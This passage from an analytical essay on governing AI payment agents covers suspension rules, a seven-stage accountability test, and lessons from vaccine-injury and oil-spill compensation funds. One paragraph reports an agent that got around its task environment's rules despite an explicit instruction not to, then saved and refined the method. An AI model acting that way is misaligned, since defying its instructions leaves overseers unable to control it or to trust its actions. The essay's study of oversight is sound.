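The bank must also decide whether the agent may continue. It should write the rule beforehand rather than debate it on the day, when the people who installed the agent have reason to defend it. The bank can base the rule on the estimates in its register. Single errors occur at a rate of 0.1 a year, so two independent errors would fall on the same working day about once in 50,000 years. The common shock has a probability of 1 in 1,000 each year. If these estimates are roughly right, two errors on one day are about 50 times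 more likely to come from a shock than from coincidence. The bank should therefore suspend every agent running the same version after a second error on the same day, without waiting for an explanation. Its staff would then send about 40 payments a day by hand, which is manageable if they have practised.

Zabolotnii proposes more general rules for reducing an agent's authority. If a required condition fails or nobody can establish whether it holds, the system must retry (a limited number of times), switch to another component, pass the case to a person, hold it or stop. Passing the case to a person doesn't clear the fault, and if the person misses the deadline, the action stays blocked. In a test with 24 invented episodes and 72 attempted actions, the rules gave the same answer as two AI judges every time. A separately built alternative did too, so the test supports the general approach more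 than this version of it.

Restoring an agent's authority needs as much care as removing it. Zabolotnii recounts a case in which an agent found a way around the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The agent saved the method for later use, and an automatic process for refining its skills then improved the method. If the bank suspended an agent like this for a week and restarted it with its saved skills, the agent would still have that method.

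### Following one payment through seven stages

A plan can contain all these parts and still fail because they don't connect. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) propose a test for this in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, which is to follow a single action through seven stages, from permission to complaint. They argue that as people stop watching each step, the work of verifying an agent's actions moves into the software and procedures around the agent. The right-hand column below applies their test to the misdirected house payment.

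| Stage | What someone should be able to find out | A missing link the bank might discover |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the act, and how far | The mandate covers the customer but doesn't mention effects on the seller |
| Action | Which step changed something outside | The log shows a "completed task" and not the moment the money left |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect | The agent's version number is missing |
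| Checkpoint | Where someone could still have stopped it | The approval screen appeared after the payment went out |
| Validation | What independent evidence supported it | The approver saw only the agent's own summary |
| Recovery | How someone can repair the effect, and by when | A refund needs a manager who is away until Monday |
| Contestation | How an affected person can get a review | The complaints form requires a customer number, and the seller has none |

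Shi and DiFranzo also used the seven stages to examine 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 40 clearly showed which tools an agent used, and 37 clearly showed a record of what it did. Only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before the action that mattered, 4 an independent validator, 2 a means of recovery, and 1 a way for affected people to object. That last document was about contestable AI in general and didn't describe a working agent.

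These counts come from a single coder and a sample chosen for its technical detail. They also cover only what companies and researchers publish, and a bank might have a good refund process that it never describes. Many more documents (38 of the 63) mentioned recovery without explaining it. Still, the pattern fits the earlier examples. Within hours, Crane could reconstruct what the agent had done at PocketOS, but for more than a day nobody could tell him whether he would get the data back.

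Shi and DiFranzo want more evidence and independent review before acts that are harder to repair. They don't recommend recording everything, because detailed logs expose the private data of customers and staff. A bank could keep short records of routine payments and preserve the full set only when a dispute begins, provided it keeps the records long enough for people to discover any harm.

The same test applies to official guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, build technical controls and help users act responsibly. Shi and DiFranzo place it alongside the EU AI Act and US guidance on AI risk, and argue that such commitments matter only if they change what happens to a particular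 action. A bank that claims human oversight should be able to point to the moment when a person could have stopped the house payment. If it claims to offer redress, the seller should be able to reach someone before the evidence disappears.

A bank can also learn from failures elsewhere. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. If another bank reported that a model update was misdirecting payments, this bank could suspend its own agents before their first error. But *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it. An alert that arrives a month later won't help a bank whose payments go out in seconds,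 so the bank would do better to put a notification deadline in its contract with the model's supplier.

### How no-fault funds have performed

Two American no-fault schemes, which pay for medical injuries without proof of carelessness, show how much the details of such a fund matter.

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has operated since 1988. For injuries on an official list that meet its requirements, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause unless the government proves otherwise. By August 2026 the program had compensated 13,310 petitions, dismissed 13,360, and paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the US health agency that administers it. Recent petitions have succeeded more often. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,452 compensated petitions among the 1,713 that the court decided between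 June 2024 and November 2025, or about 85%.

The scheme takes two to three years on average to reach a decision, and legal fees and costs made up about 31% of the $207 million it spent in the 2025 financial year. It pays reasonable legal fees even for many petitions that fail, which helps people who can't afford a lawyer to apply. Around 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the health department hasn't concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A payment is therefore weak evidence of what happened, and the scheme can't replace an investigation.

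Claims about COVID-19 vaccines go to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which covers treatments and vaccines used in emergencies, rather than to this scheme (CBS News, *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court*). The pandemic was a common shock for that program, which received 13,333 claims about COVID-19, compared with 491 of all kinds in its first decade. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) puts the increase at about 27 times. By June 2024 the program had decided only a quarter of all its claims, according to *COVID-19*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO reports that the agency running the program hired more staff, opened an online claims site and began work on a list of presumed injuries.

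HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,760 claims, of which 6,756 were still waiting for a decision. Of the 8,004 claims decided, the program found only 149 eligible, and it had paid 90 people. Many of the claims may have been unfounded, but 73% of the refusals had nothing to do with causation. The program turned down 3,081 claims because required medical records were missing and 2,673 because the claimant missed the one-year deadline.

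A bank designing its own fund can avoid both problems. It already has the payment records, so it shouldn't ask the victim to produce them. It can also start the time limit when the victim receives notice of the error rather than when the money left. Decisions would be faster if the bank listed the cases it will presume to be errors and pay, such as money reaching an account other than the one the customer named. It also needs enough staff, or an arrangement to borrow some, to handle 40 claims arriving at once.

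The international funds for oil spills are closer to what an AI industry might build. Governments manage them and the oil industry finances them. They usually pay after the shipowner's insurer has paid a first layer. They have dealt with more than 150 incidents over 45 years, with up to $1 billion available, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). After the tanker Princess Empress sank off the Philippines in 2023, they settled 34,063 claims. Many spill victims are fishing families who could hardly sue a shipping company abroad.

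Large numbers of claims slow these funds too. After the Terranova spilled oil in Philippine waters in July 2024, the funds opened claims offices and sent mobile centres to the affected towns. By November 2025, people had submitted 34,832 claims, but staff had entered only 21,028 of them, about 60%, in the claims system (International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*).

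Ships without proper insurance are a more serious threat. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* describes the concern that the main fund may have to pay more if a shipowner or insurer fails to provide the first layer of compensation. In March 2025 the funds issued guidance for investigating spills in which nobody can establish a ship's registration or insurance. Ownerless AI agents would create the same difficulty for an AI fund, leaving careful companies to pay for agents whose operators had contributed nothing.

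### Accident investigators and resolution plans

None of these funds exists mainly to find out why harm occurred. Aviation gives that job to separate bodies. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air-accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, a claimant can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This protection makes people more willing to speak openly, but it could leave victims worse off if they couldn't get the underlying facts either. A bank could separate investigation from compensation in the same way and still give victims the logs, keeping only the investigator's opinions out of the claim.

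Accident investigation has helped make flying far safer over several decades, although better aircraft and training deserve much of the credit. But the Boeing 737 MAX showed that finding a likely cause doesn't protect passengers if the aircraft keeps flying. A crash in Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people, and within weeks the authorities had connected it to false readings from a sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The same could happen with an AI model that hundreds of banks use, so the suspension rule should take effect before investigators publish their final report.

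Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required large banks to plan for their own failure. These resolution plans describe how the authorities could close or restructure a bank while its essential services continue. An equivalent plan for an AI system would specify who takes over the payments when a supplier collapses or an agent loses its authority.

Resolution plans for failing banks have a mixed record. When Credit Suisse neared collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready, but they arranged a government-supported takeover by its rival UBS instead, partly because they feared what the plan would do to financial markets. Customers kept their services, so the outcome was much better than a disorderly failure. Managers at a bank may be just as reluctant to switch off an AI agent that handles all its payments. The bank can reduce that reluctance by suspending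 the agent for a day twice a year and having staff do its work, which would also show whether they still know how to do it.

### Whether a ready fund makes people careless

Whether a bank with money set aside for harm will take less trouble to prevent it depends largely on whose money it is. Suppose phoning suppliers would halve the single errors in the register, saving $10,000 a year at a cost of $6,000. If the bank pays for its own errors, it makes the calls. If an industry fund pays 90% of each loss and the bank's contribution is fixed, the calls save the bank only $1,000, so it stops making them.

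The fund can restore most of the incentive by making the bank pay the first $150,000 of each $200,000 loss. The calls then save the bank $7,500, which is more than they cost, and the victim still receives the full amount. Contributions that rise after each claim would have a similar effect, though they might also tempt the bank to hide its errors.

Existing funds don't always base contributions on how careful the contributors are. Oil companies contribute according to how much oil they receive, and a flat tax on each dose finances the older vaccine scheme. Both industries rely on safety regulation to encourage much of the care that liability would otherwise encourage. We can't tell from claims statistics whether the funds have made anyone less careful, because the statistics cover payments to victims and not precautions.

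The objection is weaker against a fund that the bank fills itself. The bank loses money with every error, just as it would without a fund, and the victim gets paid sooner. Managers may still come to see harm as a routine expense, especially when the annual sum is small. The investigation and the suspension rule should therefore apply equally whether or not the fund has paid the victim, and the register's owner should have to explain each withdrawal to the board.

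An industry fund also needs protection from operators who plan to leave their losses to everyone else. The pre-commit check can block a payment unless the operator's own first layer of cover is in force at that moment. Ship inspection offers less protection, because a port authority may learn that a tanker has no valid insurance only after an oil spill.
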